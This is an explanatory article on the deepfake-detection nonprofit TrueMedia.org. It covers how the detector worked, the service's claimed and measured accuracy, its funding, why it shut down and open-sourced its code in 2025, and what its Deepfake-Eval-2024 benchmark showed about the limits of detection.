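# The shutdown of TrueMedia.org, Oren Etzioni's deepfake detection nonprofit, in January 2025

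## 2024: why TrueMedia.org was founded and how its detector worked

TrueMedia.org was a Seattle nonprofit that ran a free website for spotting images, videos and audio recordings made or altered with AI. It launched in January 2024, at the start of a year of elections in India, the European Union, Britain, the United States and elsewhere, and concentrated on political material. In January 2025 it closed the website and released its models and code for anyone to use. Its founder, Oren Etzioni, is a professor emeritus of computer science at the University of Washington. He was the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle research institute, from 2013 until late 2022.

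### Deepfakes, cheap fakes and detectors

A deepfake is an image, video or audio clip generated or altered with AI so that it can pass for a real recording. AI can swap one face for another, change an expression, match a speaker's lips to new audio or clone a voice. A cheap fake misleads without any AI. GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, a guide for investigative reporters, gives as examples footage from one place passed off as footage from another, audio crudely spliced into a video, and doctored captions.

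Both kinds circulated after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump on 13 July 2024. DFRLab's *How AI tools fueled online conspiracy theories after Trump assassination attempt* (2024) documents an altered press photograph in which the Secret Service agents around Trump are smiling. It also documents people dismissing real footage as fake. The benefit someone gains from such a dismissal is called the liar's dividend.

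A detector is a model trained to estimate whether a piece of media is AI-made or real. It outputs a score based on traces that generation or editing tends to leave, such as odd patterns of pixel noise, patches of blur, seams around a face, or statistical regularities in a cloned voice. The score doesn't measure whether the media's message is true, so a genuine video with a false caption should pass. Etzioni deliberately accepted that limit, telling the audience at the *IA Summit 2024*, run by the Seattle venture capital firm Madrona, that fact-checking was "a slippery slope". TrueMedia would provide the technical finding and leave others to judge its political meaning.

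### The forecast

In an Associated Press story that Fortune (2023) carried in late December, Etzioni predicted "a tsunami of misinformation" in the coming presidential election. "I can't prove that. I hope to be proven wrong," he added. He imagined fake footage of President Biden being rushed to a hospital, a run on the banks, or bombings that never happened. According to the story, there was reason to worry because AI tools had made convincing fakes cheap and quick to produce, and platforms were retreating from moderation. One advocacy group counted 17 policies against hate and misinformation that X, Meta and YouTube had removed.

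The organisation's launch statement, *Announcing TrueMedia.org* (2024), repeated the tsunami metaphor. It argued that well-funded states had once been the main source of disinformation, but with the price of forgery falling, it expected "disinformation terrorism" by people with no such backing. Etzioni was still confident that spring. He offered to bet a thousand dollars at even odds on an unprecedented wave of deepfakes by November, in ZDNET's *More political deepfakes exist than you think, according to this AI expert*.

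Etzioni traces TrueMedia.org to a small meeting on AI with President Biden and Governor Gavin Newsom in San Francisco in the summer of 2023. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology (2024), he recalled arriving as an optimist with an exciting idea to pitch. He said he changed his mind when the centre's Tristan Harris pointed out at the meeting that a single fake, such as a picture of the Pentagon being bombed, could jolt a whole economy. Etzioni became preoccupied with the possibility of a fake released a day or two before a close vote. Soon afterwards, two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording appeared in which a candidate seemed to discuss rigging the result. When Etzioni looked for tools that an ordinary newsroom or election office could use against such fakes, he found almost none.

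In January 2024, a robocall in a clone of Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. It reached 20,000 residents, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The call confirmed a fear Etzioni already had. His engineers were already at work when it went out, although some accounts include it in TrueMedia.org's origin story.

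The two cases proved that such attacks were possible, but not how common they would be or how many votes they could change. The research in the WashU piece gives some reason to doubt that deepfakes persuade better than older kinds of fake news. At the Madrona event in October, Etzioni could not tell whether the chance of serious interference was one in a thousand or one in twenty. He granted that the forecast tsunami had not emerged, but argued that views were a better measure than the number of fakes, since one fake video of Kamala Harris, shared by Elon Musk, had drawn tens of millions of views.

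### Money, staff and access

Aerin Kim, the project's first machine-learning engineer and later the leader of that team, says in *From Deepfake Detection to AI Video Generation* that development began in December 2023 and that the first working product was ready about three months later. The public launch fell in between, on 31 January 2024. Garrett Camp, a co-founder of Uber, funded the project through the nonprofit foundation Camp.org. The Seattle technology news site GeekWire described it as a multimillion-dollar project, and according to Kim, Camp was the only funder in the first year.

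GeekWire put TrueMedia.org's team at about 15 people, counting employees, volunteers and interns. Michael Bayne built the servers and software behind the website without pay, and several of the machine-learning engineers had been students until the previous semester.

Journalists and fact-checkers got access on 2 April 2024. TrueMedia vetted users at first, GeekWire reported, partly so that makers of deepfakes could not study the tool and learn to evade it. For the same reason, it published neither its methods nor its training data, which left outsiders with little means of checking the tool. When ZDNET raised this with Etzioni, he conceded it was "a fair question" and replied that the verdicts were public and open to challenge. In September the organisation dropped the restriction on access, announcing the change in *TrueMedia.org Makes Deepfake Detection Tool Freely Available to Public*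 (2024).

### One submission, step by step

In June 2024 a reporter tried the tool on a video in which Florida governor Ron DeSantis appeared to announce that he was leaving the Republican presidential race. Marketplace's *Deepfake detectors promise to tell truth from AI-generated fiction. Do they work?* (2024) describes the test.

Users pasted a link to a social media post or uploaded a file. TrueMedia's *FAQ* gives a size limit of 100 megabytes and lists TikTok, X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and several other sites as accepted sources. Extracting the video from a link was difficult because every platform embeds media differently and many try to block automated downloads. A separate program, MediaRes, did this with an extractor built for each platform and a fallback when the first method failed. Kim had met start-ups in the field that gave up and made their users upload everything by hand.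 If somebody had already submitted the same item, the site returned the stored result immediately. Otherwise, the analysis took a minute or two.

The system then sent the file to many detectors in parallel. Most belonged to outside companies, including Hive, Reality Defender, Sensity and the audio specialist Pindrop. TrueMedia paid to use at least some of them, and the cost of running the service was later a factor in the decision to close it. The rest were TrueMedia's own. GeekWire counted six in-house models, and Kim describes six but elsewhere says eight were in production.

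Three of the six models handled video. GenConViT examined single frames, and TrueMedia ran it on only a sample of them to save time, since a clip has 25 or more per second. It was the best of the in-house models, but frame-by-frame analysis misses anything that shows only in motion. FTCN and StyleFlow analysed sequences of frames. FTCN searched for inconsistencies over time, while StyleFlow searched for facial features that varied less from moment to moment than a real person's do.

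For images, the engineers started with a method called DIRE, which uses an image generator to reconstruct a picture and then measures how much the reconstruction differs from the original. Generators reproduce AI-made pictures more accurately than photographs, so a small difference suggests a fake. DIRE worked but needed a lot of computing. A smaller version, DistilDIRE, ran about three times as fast, but the team came to prefer UniversalFakeDetect, which skips the reconstruction. It uses CLIP, an existing network trained on pictures and their captions, to turn an image into a list of numbers. It then checks whether that list is closer to those of known fakes or known real images.

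Unlike the other models, the audio model transcribed the speech and had a language model assess the wording, the coherence of the story and its fit with known facts. This tested plausibility more than sound, so an unremarkable, believable lie would presumably pass.

Most of these designs came from outside researchers, though TrueMedia's own engineers developed DistilDIRE. The engineers ran every deepfake detector they could find on the code-sharing site GitHub, kept the promising ones and fine-tuned them, which means training them further on a smaller, more relevant dataset. Real political deepfakes with reliable labels were scarce, so the engineers also generated their own fakes to cover poor lighting and a wider range of faces. The service also ran a reverse image search to check whether a picture was a modified copy of an older one.

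TrueMedia.org used many detectors because, as Etzioni said in nearly every interview, there is no silver bullet. A model that finds the seams of a face swap may be useless on a fully generated scene, and a voice model can't help with a silent clip. Pooling detectors can also improve accuracy statistically. If five detectors are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. Real detectors gain less than this because models trained on similar data tend to fail on the same items. Etzioni nonetheless told the Madrona audience that the ensemble, the full set of detectors with their scores combined, was substantially more accurate than any single detector on the media that users sent in. Kim credits him with the combination rule, a vote that took account of each model's confidence.

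Users saw a red label for "highly suspicious", yellow for "uncertain" or green for "authentic", with the individual scores underneath. The DeSantis video got a red label after ten models analysed it, five for the voice and five for the face. Etzioni read out scores of 100% confidence for both to the reporter. These scores are the models' ratings of their own output, not error rates, although he argued that when so many models agree at that level a user can be "virtually certain".

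By the autumn, TrueMedia employed analysts in the United States who reviewed queries after the automatic verdict and corrected mistakes. Users could still act on a wrong verdict before an analyst corrected it.

Users of X could have a post's media checked by replying to the post and tagging @truemediabot, which answered in the thread. One part of the program checked X every five minutes for new mentions and submitted any media it found to the main service. Another checked every five seconds for finished analyses and posted one of several prepared replies, depending on whether the confidence was low, uncertain or high. The bot also turned out to be the team's easiest way to collect examples for its own dataset.

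The Trump shooting tested whether the service would wrongly flag real photographs. Within hours, GeekWire reported, reporters submitted a *New York Times* picture that seemed to show a bullet in the air behind Trump's head and the Associated Press picture of Trump with a raised fist. The tool correctly found little sign of manipulation in either. TrueMedia says it also identified the image of the smiling agents as a fake. But much of the false information that day consisted of plain-text rumours, which media detectors cannot analyse.

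### The 90% figure

Published successes like these cannot show how often the tool was wrong. The only figure TrueMedia gave for this was its own measurement of about 90% accuracy. Etzioni cited it for images, video and audio combined at the April release, and NewsNation found it on the website as a "baseline". He admitted to "plenty of errors" in a September conversation with the journalist Katherine Long, excerpts of which Price (2024) published in *Q&A*. By October he was saying that accuracy was "comfortably above 90%", which he noted still meant up to ten mistakes in a hundred queries.

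Kim says the team tested its models on media that users had submitted, leaving out the portion it had used for retraining. This in-the-wild data, which had circulated among real users, is a harder and more realistic test than fakes produced in a laboratory. For video, Kim reports a precision of about 92%, meaning that share of flagged items really were fake. Recall, the share of fakes that the system flags, was around 75%, so it missed about one fake video in four.

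With this precision and recall, accuracy exceeds 90% only if fewer than a third of the videos are fake. Suppose users submit 1,000 videos and 300 are fake. At 75% recall the system catches 225 and misses 75, and at 92% precision it wrongly flags about 20 real ones. Those 95 errors put accuracy just over 90%. If 500 are fake, the system makes about 158 errors and accuracy drops to 84%. So if Kim's "exceeding 90%" refers to the same videos, a tool that called every one of them real would have scored at least 68%. Etzioni was even more generous on Marketplace, saying that TrueMedia was "well above 90% in detecting" deepfakes found in the wild, which a listener would naturally take as a claim about recall.

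The detector also flagged some genuine clips as fake, for reasons the team knew well. Compression and background noise, both common on social media, made clips look manipulated, and so did the quick cuts in heavily edited TikTok videos. Making the models less sensitive reduced these false alarms but let more fakes through. Outsiders could not test any of this until March 2025, when many of the same submissions went into a public benchmark, *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025).

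## January 2025: why the service closed and what it released

On 7 January 2025 TrueMedia.org told its users that the website would soon close and that they had until 13 January to log in and download their records. The service had analysed more than 60,000 images, videos and audio clips, according to the closing notice, *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025). That is a little over 200 a day since journalists first got access in April 2024. TrueMedia.org released its code on 27 January.

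### Etzioni's reasons

Etzioni explained the decision to GeekWire, saying that the service was expensive to maintain and that he had conceived it as a project for 2024. With the American election over, he said, "this just seemed to be a natural ending point." The group had considered raising more money or becoming a for-profit company, but concluded that this did not fit its charter. Under the circumstances, he thought releasing the technology would do the most good.

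TrueMedia's mission explains its refusal to become a business better than its refusal to seek donations. Its 2024 tax return, which the nonprofit-data site Siviq reproduces, gives the mission as building a detection tool and sharing it "free of charge to users around the world". A company that needed to make money could hardly have done that. But the mission didn't rule out asking for donations, and TrueMedia reported no fundraising spending that year. The original plan to stop after the election probably mattered more.

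Etzioni told GeekWire that he would return to the for-profit world because "it's too exciting a time not to be doing an AI startup". He didn't give this as a reason for closing TrueMedia, but the service would have been hard to continue without him, since he had secured the main donor and, according to Kim, tested the models every day. TrueMedia reported keeping no board minutes in 2024, so there are none to check Etzioni's account against.

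### Who paid, and for what

The tax return shows income of $3.12 million in 2024, of which $3.00 million came from donations. The public copy withholds the donors' names. Kim mentions only Camp, but TrueMedia's *FAQ* called Camp's foundation the "lead" backer and invited other gifts, so smaller donors may have contributed as well. Spending came to $2.68 million:

| Item | Spending in 2024 | Share |
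|---|---|---|
| Staff pay, benefits and payroll taxes | $1,149,606 | 43% |
| Outside services, other than legal | $675,183 | 25% |
| Office space | $192,958 | 7% |
| "Partners" | $187,529 | 7% |
| Information technology | $185,124 | 7% |
| Advertising | $118,419 | 4% |
| Travel, office costs, insurance, legal fees | $166,711 | 6% |

"Partners" presumably means the companies whose detectors TrueMedia used, although the return doesn't define the word. If so, they received about $3 for each item analysed, and computing cost about another $3. Total spending was closer to $45 an item, much of it for building the system. Most of the high cost that Etzioni mentioned therefore came from paying people. A smaller team could perhaps have kept the website running for much less, but its detectors would have fallen behind as image and voice generators improved.

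These figures may not cover the whole project, because TrueMedia's sister charity, the TrueMedia Educational Foundation, also listed deepfake detection as its activity and had separate accounts. The two charities reported no transfers between them.

Relying on outside vendors also made growth expensive. ZDNET reported that TrueMedia was paying at least two, Reality Defender and Sensity, though the price per query is not public. More users meant higher bills, except when the system could return a stored result, but did not bring in more income.

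TrueMedia's own models ran on the servers of OctoAI, a cloud company founded by a friend of Etzioni's. Carambio (2024) quotes Etzioni in *How OctoAI is Helping TrueMedia to Combat Deepfakes* as saying that OctoAI's lower running costs were important to a nonprofit. Nvidia later bought OctoAI, and the hosting service ended. Kim, who had moved eight models there, had found no equivalent. Kim doesn't blame the closure on this, but TrueMedia would have needed another host for the models to stay open.

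At the end of 2024, TrueMedia had $443,000 left, enough for about two months at that year's rate of spending. To continue, it would have needed a new funding commitment from Camp or someone else almost immediately.

TrueMedia was unlikely to stay open on fees from customers. Its public website was free, but it earned $94,000 in fees for "Deepfake Detection", about 3% of its income. The return doesn't name the payers. Kim recalls a pilot with a leading social media company, which may account for some of the money, and found the budget "surprisingly modest". Kim had previously worked at Scale AI, a supplier of training data, where customers building self-driving cars or language models spent heavily. Social media companies had less reason to spend, because deepfakes often increased engagement and users' fact-checking notes cost the platforms nothing.

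Etzioni had reached a similar view by October. He told the Center for Humane Technology that detection would add very little to the large platforms' computing costs, and that the real disincentive was the revenue from material people click on. He and Kim were both describing companies that had shown little interest in their product, so their accounts give only one side. Kim saw a more serious threat in personal scams, such as a fake emergency call asking for a wire transfer, where no crowd of users can check the claim. TrueMedia's mandate was political, so it left that market to others.

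Kim concluded that detecting fakes after they have spread costs more than marking media when it is created, because detection takes so many models. But Kim thought that C2PA, a standard for recording where a file came from, had stagnated because companies had no incentive to adopt it. Etzioni had objected in October that watermarks are fairly easy to remove and do nothing unless the app displaying a picture checks for them.

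### The flood that did not come

In its closing notice, TrueMedia said it had accomplished its "foundational mission" of providing deepfake detection in elections worldwide. Etzioni told GeekWire, "There wasn't the tsunami of disinformation that we were worried about." There had been plenty of deepfakes, but fewer than he expected, and he acknowledged that he had been wrong.

The two statements are compatible, because the mission was to provide a tool. Etzioni had told ZDNET before the election that talk of protecting its integrity was "too grandiose for me" and that he just wanted the tool to be available. TrueMedia made it available, but could have done so without changing any editor's decision. The 60,000 analyses show how much the tool was used, but not how many of the items were fake or what anyone did with the verdicts.

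Etzioni never put a number on the flood he predicted, so it is hard to say how far short of it 2024 fell. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan addressed the question by examining individual cases. They had predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse, because spreading a falsehood is harder than making one.

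They examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of known uses of AI to make political content during the year's elections around the world. For each case, they judged whether the maker intended to deceive. If so, they estimated what it would have cost to make similar content without AI, by hiring a video editor, Photoshop expert or voice actor.

Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they were apparently only trying to improve their materials. One Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Kapoor and Narayanan first wrote that most of the uses were not deceptive, then corrected this to half. The non-deceptive cases are a narrow majority, 39 of 74, only if four financial scams are excluded.

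The cost estimates are more relevant to TrueMedia's founding argument that forgery was getting cheaper. None of the 39 deceptive items would have cost more than a few hundred dollars to imitate without AI. In *‘Not the AI election’*, a review for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Tuquero (2024) reports that the magician who made the fake Biden robocall said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. A human impersonator would have cost more, but a political consultant could easily have afforded one.

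Kapoor and Narayanan argue that demand matters more than price. People mostly accept falsehoods that fit what they already believe, and a crude fake is good enough for that audience. Their argument is weaker for an attack that needs thousands of different fakes, where a few hundred dollars apiece would soon add up. Etzioni feared something closer to this at Madrona's event in October, when he warned of fakes aimed at specific swing states and even specific polling stations.

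The database also contains only known cases. Kapoor and Narayanan were surprised by how few there were and acknowledged that many might be missing, though a similar list from the German Marshall Fund had only 133 entries. TrueMedia's users supplied 964 fake videos to the benchmark dataset its engineers were compiling. Those are files rather than incidents, and some may have had nothing to do with an election, but the gap suggests that public lists miss many cases. Etzioni told the Madrona audience that he had seen many fakes on Telegram or in Russian and Persian, and that together these had drawn billions of views, but he did not break down the figure.

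Fact-checkers' counts of cheap fakes are stronger evidence for his admission. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the News Literacy Project, which found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the American election. One Indian fact-checker reviewed roughly ten times as many cheap fakes and conventionally edited items as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to 1. Tuquero notes that Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation.

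All these counts depend on what fact-checkers chose to examine and whether they recognised AI. Mistakes can also inflate the number of deepfakes. In one video, which analysts linked to a Russian network, an actor played a woman accusing Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run. TrueMedia's website displayed what appears to be the same video in its gallery of deepfakes. Even so, mislabelling would have to be very common to eliminate a seven-to-one gap.

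The last-minute attack that Etzioni had worried about did not happen either. Hany Farid, a specialist in manipulated media at Berkeley, described the same threat to Michigan Public (2024): a "bombshell" image, video or recording released around election day. Daniel Schiff, who studies technology policy at Purdue University, told Tuquero that there had been no "massive eleventh hour campaign" to mislead voters about polling places and affect turnout.

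### What a quiet year can show

After this admission, Etzioni warned that "we are not prepared for a large-scale, concerted, generative AI attack". He said the absence of such an attack in 2024 didn't mean one wasn't coming.

This is a different claim from the original forecast, and the evidence of 2024 affects it much less. A flood should have been visible in a year when the tools were cheap and billions of people could vote, so its absence counts heavily against the forecast. But a rare, serious attack could easily not happen in any given election. Etzioni's range for the chance of serious interference runs from one in a thousand to one in twenty, which means an election would pass without it 99.9% of the time at the lower end and 95% at the upper end. One quiet election is therefore barely any help in telling which end is closer to the truth.

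A year of elections is somewhat more informative. If 20 countries each ran an independent risk of one in twenty, the chance that all of them would escape is about 36%, compared with 98% if each risk were one in a thousand. Twenty quiet elections would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of nearly three. But the risks are not really independent, because the same platforms and some of the same foreign governments are involved in many countries.

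The alarm may also have helped to prevent the harm people feared. Sixteen American states passed laws on AI in elections, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls, and OpenAI and Meta blocked hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates. Schiff told Tuquero that such efforts, including deepfake detection, "all mattered". Nobody has measured how much. The safeguards were also imperfect, since PolitiFact easily got Meta's image generator to make pictures that could support the false story about Haitian immigrants eating pets in Ohio.

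No one has a full account of what circulated. A report quoted by Tech Brew (2024) found malicious uses of AI in most major elections but no good evidence of a measurable effect on any result. David Evan Harris, who studies AI misinformation at Berkeley, told Tech Brew that a complete picture might never emerge unless governments made the platforms cooperate. By October 2026, Etzioni was writing in *Etzioni on AI* (2026) that the AI political advertisements he had predicted had arrived, and that they came from American campaigns.

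### The code, and what it left out

TrueMedia announced the contents of its release in *Open source release* (2025). It published detectors for images, video and audio, the full web application, the link-extraction program MediaRes, and the bot for X, which other programmers could adapt to other platforms. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change or sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. TrueMedia said it allowed commercial use to improve the detection industry.

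TrueMedia released the detectors' code without the weights, the numbers a model learns during training, so anyone using the code would first have to train the detectors. On 3 February it added a note to *ML Models Collection*, the page for the detector code, saying that it had not yet shared the weights with anyone and was still working on a policy to prevent misuse. Researchers could apply for access by email, stating their affiliation and purpose, and TrueMedia would grant it only to people it had verified.

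Caution was reasonable because a forger with a trained detector can keep adjusting a fake until it passes. But most of the designs were already public. Much of TrueMedia's contribution was the fine-tuning, and its results were stored in the weights. GenConViT, the best of the in-house video models, also had a separate licence, so the MIT terms did not cover it.

According to the setup instructions in *deepfake-app*, anyone who wanted to run the service again needed web hosting, a database, file storage, a user account system and a working copy of MediaRes. They also had to choose and connect their own detection services. This was the largest gap, because a code release could not transfer TrueMedia's contracts with its commercial partners. TrueMedia had measured its accuracy of about 90% on the full ensemble of detectors, which it retuned continuously, so a new operator could not assume the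 same accuracy with fewer detectors.

The in-house models needed servers, and the bot had relied on paid access to X. MediaRes would need repairs whenever a platform changed how it embedded media, and the team had already dropped YouTube because of its terms of service. TrueMedia labelled the application a historical implementation and offered no support for it. GeekWire later reported that the project had been revived at Georgetown University.

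The application included tools for labelling media and adjusting the ensemble, but a new operator would not have the analysts who had supplied the labels or the users who had sent in new fakes every day. Without both, the operator would have little current material for retraining, and detectors trained on the fakes of 2024 would become less reliable as newer generators left different traces. The benchmark published that March preserved some of the earlier material, but it contained only media from 2024.

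## March 2025: what the submitted media showed about the limits of detection

On 4 March 2025 TrueMedia's team, including Kim and Etzioni, published *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a benchmark that lets researchers compare detectors on a fixed set of items with known answers. The team built it from media that users had submitted and posts that others had flagged during the previous year. It has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites. The recordings are in 52 languages, although nearly four-fifths of the material is in English.

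### What went into the benchmark

Users submitted items through the website and the bot on X, and the team added posts that Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, had flagged as possibly manipulated. About 40 days before the election, Etzioni said on a podcast by the venture capital firm Aleph that most of the website's users were either media organisations and fact-checkers or "a somewhat haphazard assortment of concerned citizens", with fewer from political parties. He estimated that they sent in thousands of items a week. Not all of the items were political, and some came from dating scams.

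The team removed duplicates and anything without a photorealistic face. The face requirement suited the detectors, many of which analyse only faces, but it excluded scenes without people. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how a detector would handle a fake picture of the Pentagon being bombed, which Etzioni gave on the podcast as an example of the harm a single fake can do.

Three experienced labellers and four machine-learning interns labelled the rest. They used reverse image searches to look for the original, consulted fact-checking sites, and examined each item for signs of AI such as merged fingers or lips slightly out of sync with the sound. If any part of an item was AI-made, they labelled the whole item fake. They labelled genuine footage real even if its caption was misleading, so a detector that called such footage real was counted as correct. They discarded items they could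 not classify. Among the items they kept, 964 of the 2,036 videos, 710 of the 1,820 audio recordings and 1,208 of the images were fake.

To check the labels, the team leader reviewed a random tenth of the items and disagreed with 6.6% of the video labels, 7.9% of the audio labels and 9% of the image labels. Most disagreements were over whether there was enough evidence for a verdict. One person said "real" and the other "fake" for only 2.1% of the videos, 0.6% of the audio clips and none of the images. The team concluded that a good detector should reach at least 90% accuracy.

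But people applying the same rules can agree and still be wrong. An image with no traceable source needed at least three visible signs of AI to count as fake, so a flawless forgery would probably have been discarded, though newsrooms most need a detector in such cases. The labellers could also look up where a clip came from, while the detectors had only the file, so 90% is not a human score directly comparable with theirs.

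The audio labels have a more serious weakness. Synthetic speech is hard to recognise by ear, and when the labellers could not find a recording's source, they marked it as fake only if it had audible signs of AI and at least two commercial detectors rated it fake. The team then tested commercial detectors against those labels, and acknowledged that this may have made the audio test easier.

### How the detectors scored

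The main measure is AUC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, the score above which an operator calls an item fake. Precision, recall and the false positive rate (the share of real items that the detector wrongly flags) do depend on it.

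The team tested nine open-source detectors as their developers had released them. It then fine-tuned each one on part of the benchmark and tested it on another part.

| Medium | Detector | AUC on its original test data | AUC on the benchmark | AUC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Video | FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Video | StyleFlow | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
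| Audio | AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Audio | RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Audio | P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Image | UniversalFakeDetect | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Image | DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Image | NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 or 0.55 |

The abstract reports that AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The table supports the audio and image figures but implies a fall of about 41% for video. These percentages understate the decline, because a detector that went from perfect to guessing would lose only half its AUC. Measured from 0.5, the AUC of guessing, the video detectors lost almost 90% of their advantage over guessing, and the audio and image detectors lost even more.

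Accuracy can hide this kind of failure. UniversalFakeDetect flagged practically every image as fake and was still right 63% of the time because 63% of the images in that test were fake. TrueMedia had chosen this design for its own image detector and also used all three video designs. However, it ran its own fine-tuned versions, which the benchmark results don't include.

Fine-tuning helped the audio detectors most. The average AUC for video rose by about 27%, although the paper's text gives 57.6%. The image detectors barely improved, unless the higher of two results for the NPR detector is correct. The main table gives 0.73 and the appendix gives 0.55. The lower figure is more consistent with the average gain stated in the text.

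Outdated training data caused much of the trouble. GenConViT and FTCN were about 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from newer generators, and fine-tuning reduced the gap to about 5%. Detectors also struggled with partly faked videos, non-English speech, noisy recordings and images with text on them. Many other errors had no visible or audible cause.

The team also tested 22 commercial models from seven companies, in the versions available in December 2024. Because the companies charged for each query, the team ran only the best two for each medium on the whole benchmark. None of these reached 90% accuracy. The best video model had an accuracy of 78% and an AUC of 0.79. The best audio model reached 89% and 0.93, though the labels gave it an advantage. For images, the main table lists a model with 82% accuracy and an AUC of 0.90, but the appendix lists another with 86% and 0.88.

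The choice of product mattered a lot. The second-best video model was right only 66% of the time and the third 59%, not far above a coin toss. TrueMedia's contracts prevented it from naming the models, so a newsroom could not use the results to decide which one to buy.

### The 90% figure again

TrueMedia had advertised that its ensemble was about 90% accurate. The benchmark can't be used to check this claim, because the paper and its appendices give no score for the ensemble's combined verdict. The omission is strange, since the team had built the ensemble and most of the submissions must already have gone through it.

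Etzioni had said that the ensemble was more accurate than any single detector. For video, Kim reported 92% precision and 75% recall, which is better overall than the best commercial model's 77% for both. But on the benchmark, where nearly half the videos are fake, Kim's figures work out to an accuracy of only about 85%.

The benchmark may be harder than everyday use, since people often sent TrueMedia media they could not judge themselves. That is a weak defence of the 90%, because Kim's team also tested on user submissions. The scoring was also lenient in some ways, since it excluded items the labellers could not settle and did not penalise detectors for files they failed to process.

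### When fakes are rare

A detector's usefulness also depends on the base rate, the share of fakes among the items it checks. The paper gives no false positive rate for the commercial models, but its other figures imply one. The best video model flagged 77% of the 964 fakes, or about 742. If those made up 77% of everything it flagged, it also flagged about 222 of the 1,072 real videos, a false positive rate of about 21%.

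The table applies those rates to 10,000 clips, first with few fakes and then with as many fakes as real clips. The benchmark suggests that user submissions were closer to the second case.

| | 100 fakes in 10,000 | 5,000 fakes in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 77 | 3,850 |
| Fakes missed | 23 | 1,150 |
| Real clips wrongly flagged | about 2,080 | 1,050 |
| Share of flagged clips that are fake | 4% | 79% |
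| Share of unflagged clips that are fake | 0.3% | 23% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but a flag is weaker evidence when fakes are rare. A flag is a fairly strong warning when half the clips are fake, but when one in a hundred is fake, a reviewer would have to examine more than 2,100 flagged clips to find 77 fakes. A detector that worked tolerably for journalists who already doubted a clip could therefore be nearly useless to a platform that scanned every upload. Etzioni had argued that large platforms could easily afford the computing, but they would also have to deal with the false alarms. Each false alarm could also add to the liar's dividend, since a politician caught on a genuine recording could cite the flag as evidence that it was fake.

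No one knows the true base rate on social media. In October 2026 CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reported Hany Farid's estimate that half of widely viewed internet content is fake. If he is right, and by "fake" he means AI-made, the right-hand column would roughly apply to a detector that checked only the most popular posts.

An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but then the detector misses more fakes. Miyachi and Uys (2026) measured this trade-off in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, testing a product from their own company, BitMind, on TrueMedia's benchmark. When they set the threshold to flag only 1% of real items, the product caught 58% of the fake images and 24% of the fake videos. At those rates, in a set of 10,000 videos containing 100 fakes, it would catch 24 fakes and wrongly flag 99 real videos.

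### Results since 2024

Some of the poor scores of 2024 came from how the team had trained the detectors. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) trained the design behind UniversalFakeDetect with better settings, which raised its accuracy on the benchmark's images from 63% to 81%, close to the 82% in the main table for commercial models. A free detector could thus nearly match a paid one on images, at least for a team with the skill to train it. The benchmark's score for this design may also be a poor guide to the accuracy of the version TrueMedia ran.

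BitMind's scores show that the best results have changed little. On images, its product had an AUC of 0.915 and was right 85.8% of the time, about the same as the best commercial models of December 2024. On video, its AUC of 0.82 was slightly above the earlier best, but its accuracy of 73% was below the earlier 78%. The video test used 814 clips, so the comparison is not exact. At its normal threshold, the product missed 42% of the fake videos. Miyachi and Uys were testing a product they sell, but they reported these weaknesses and cited an independent audit that found low recall in public detection tools, including their own.

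BitMind tries to keep its detector current by running a competition. Some participants earn rewards for fakes that fool existing detectors, while others compete to build detectors that catch them. To find out whether updates helped, Miyachi and Uys tested successive versions on media from recent generators. Between the November 2025 and April 2026 versions, the AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.90 for images and from 0.86 to 0.94 for video. The later versions had been trained on other media from the same generators, so the test measured the benefit of keeping the detector up to date, not its ability to recognise fakes from generators it had never seen.

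The benchmark's fakes also date from 2024, and verified researchers have been able to obtain them since its release, so a high score in 2026 may reflect familiarity with old methods. The gap between laboratory and real-world results also appears with other datasets. The survey *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) reports an AUC of around 99% for one detector on controlled datasets, but only 80–81% on WildDeepfake, an older collection of fakes from the internet.

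Farid, who had moved from Berkeley to Dartmouth by the time of Bassett's 2026 profile, *Dartmouth's Hany Farid Confronts the Rise of AI-Generated Fakes*, has described the same problem as an expert. According to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026), he said that deepfakes had become good enough to evade tools he created to spot them. PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026), summarising a *New York Times* profile, reports that he had begun to fail his own tests of whether people can tell real media from AI-made media. "I feel like I'm going blind," he said. Farid has a commercial interest in the subject because he co-founded the detection company GetReal, as Maiberg (2026) notes in *The Future of Deepfakes and the Decline of Reality (With Hany Farid)*, but admitting that fakes get past his tools does little to serve that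 interest.

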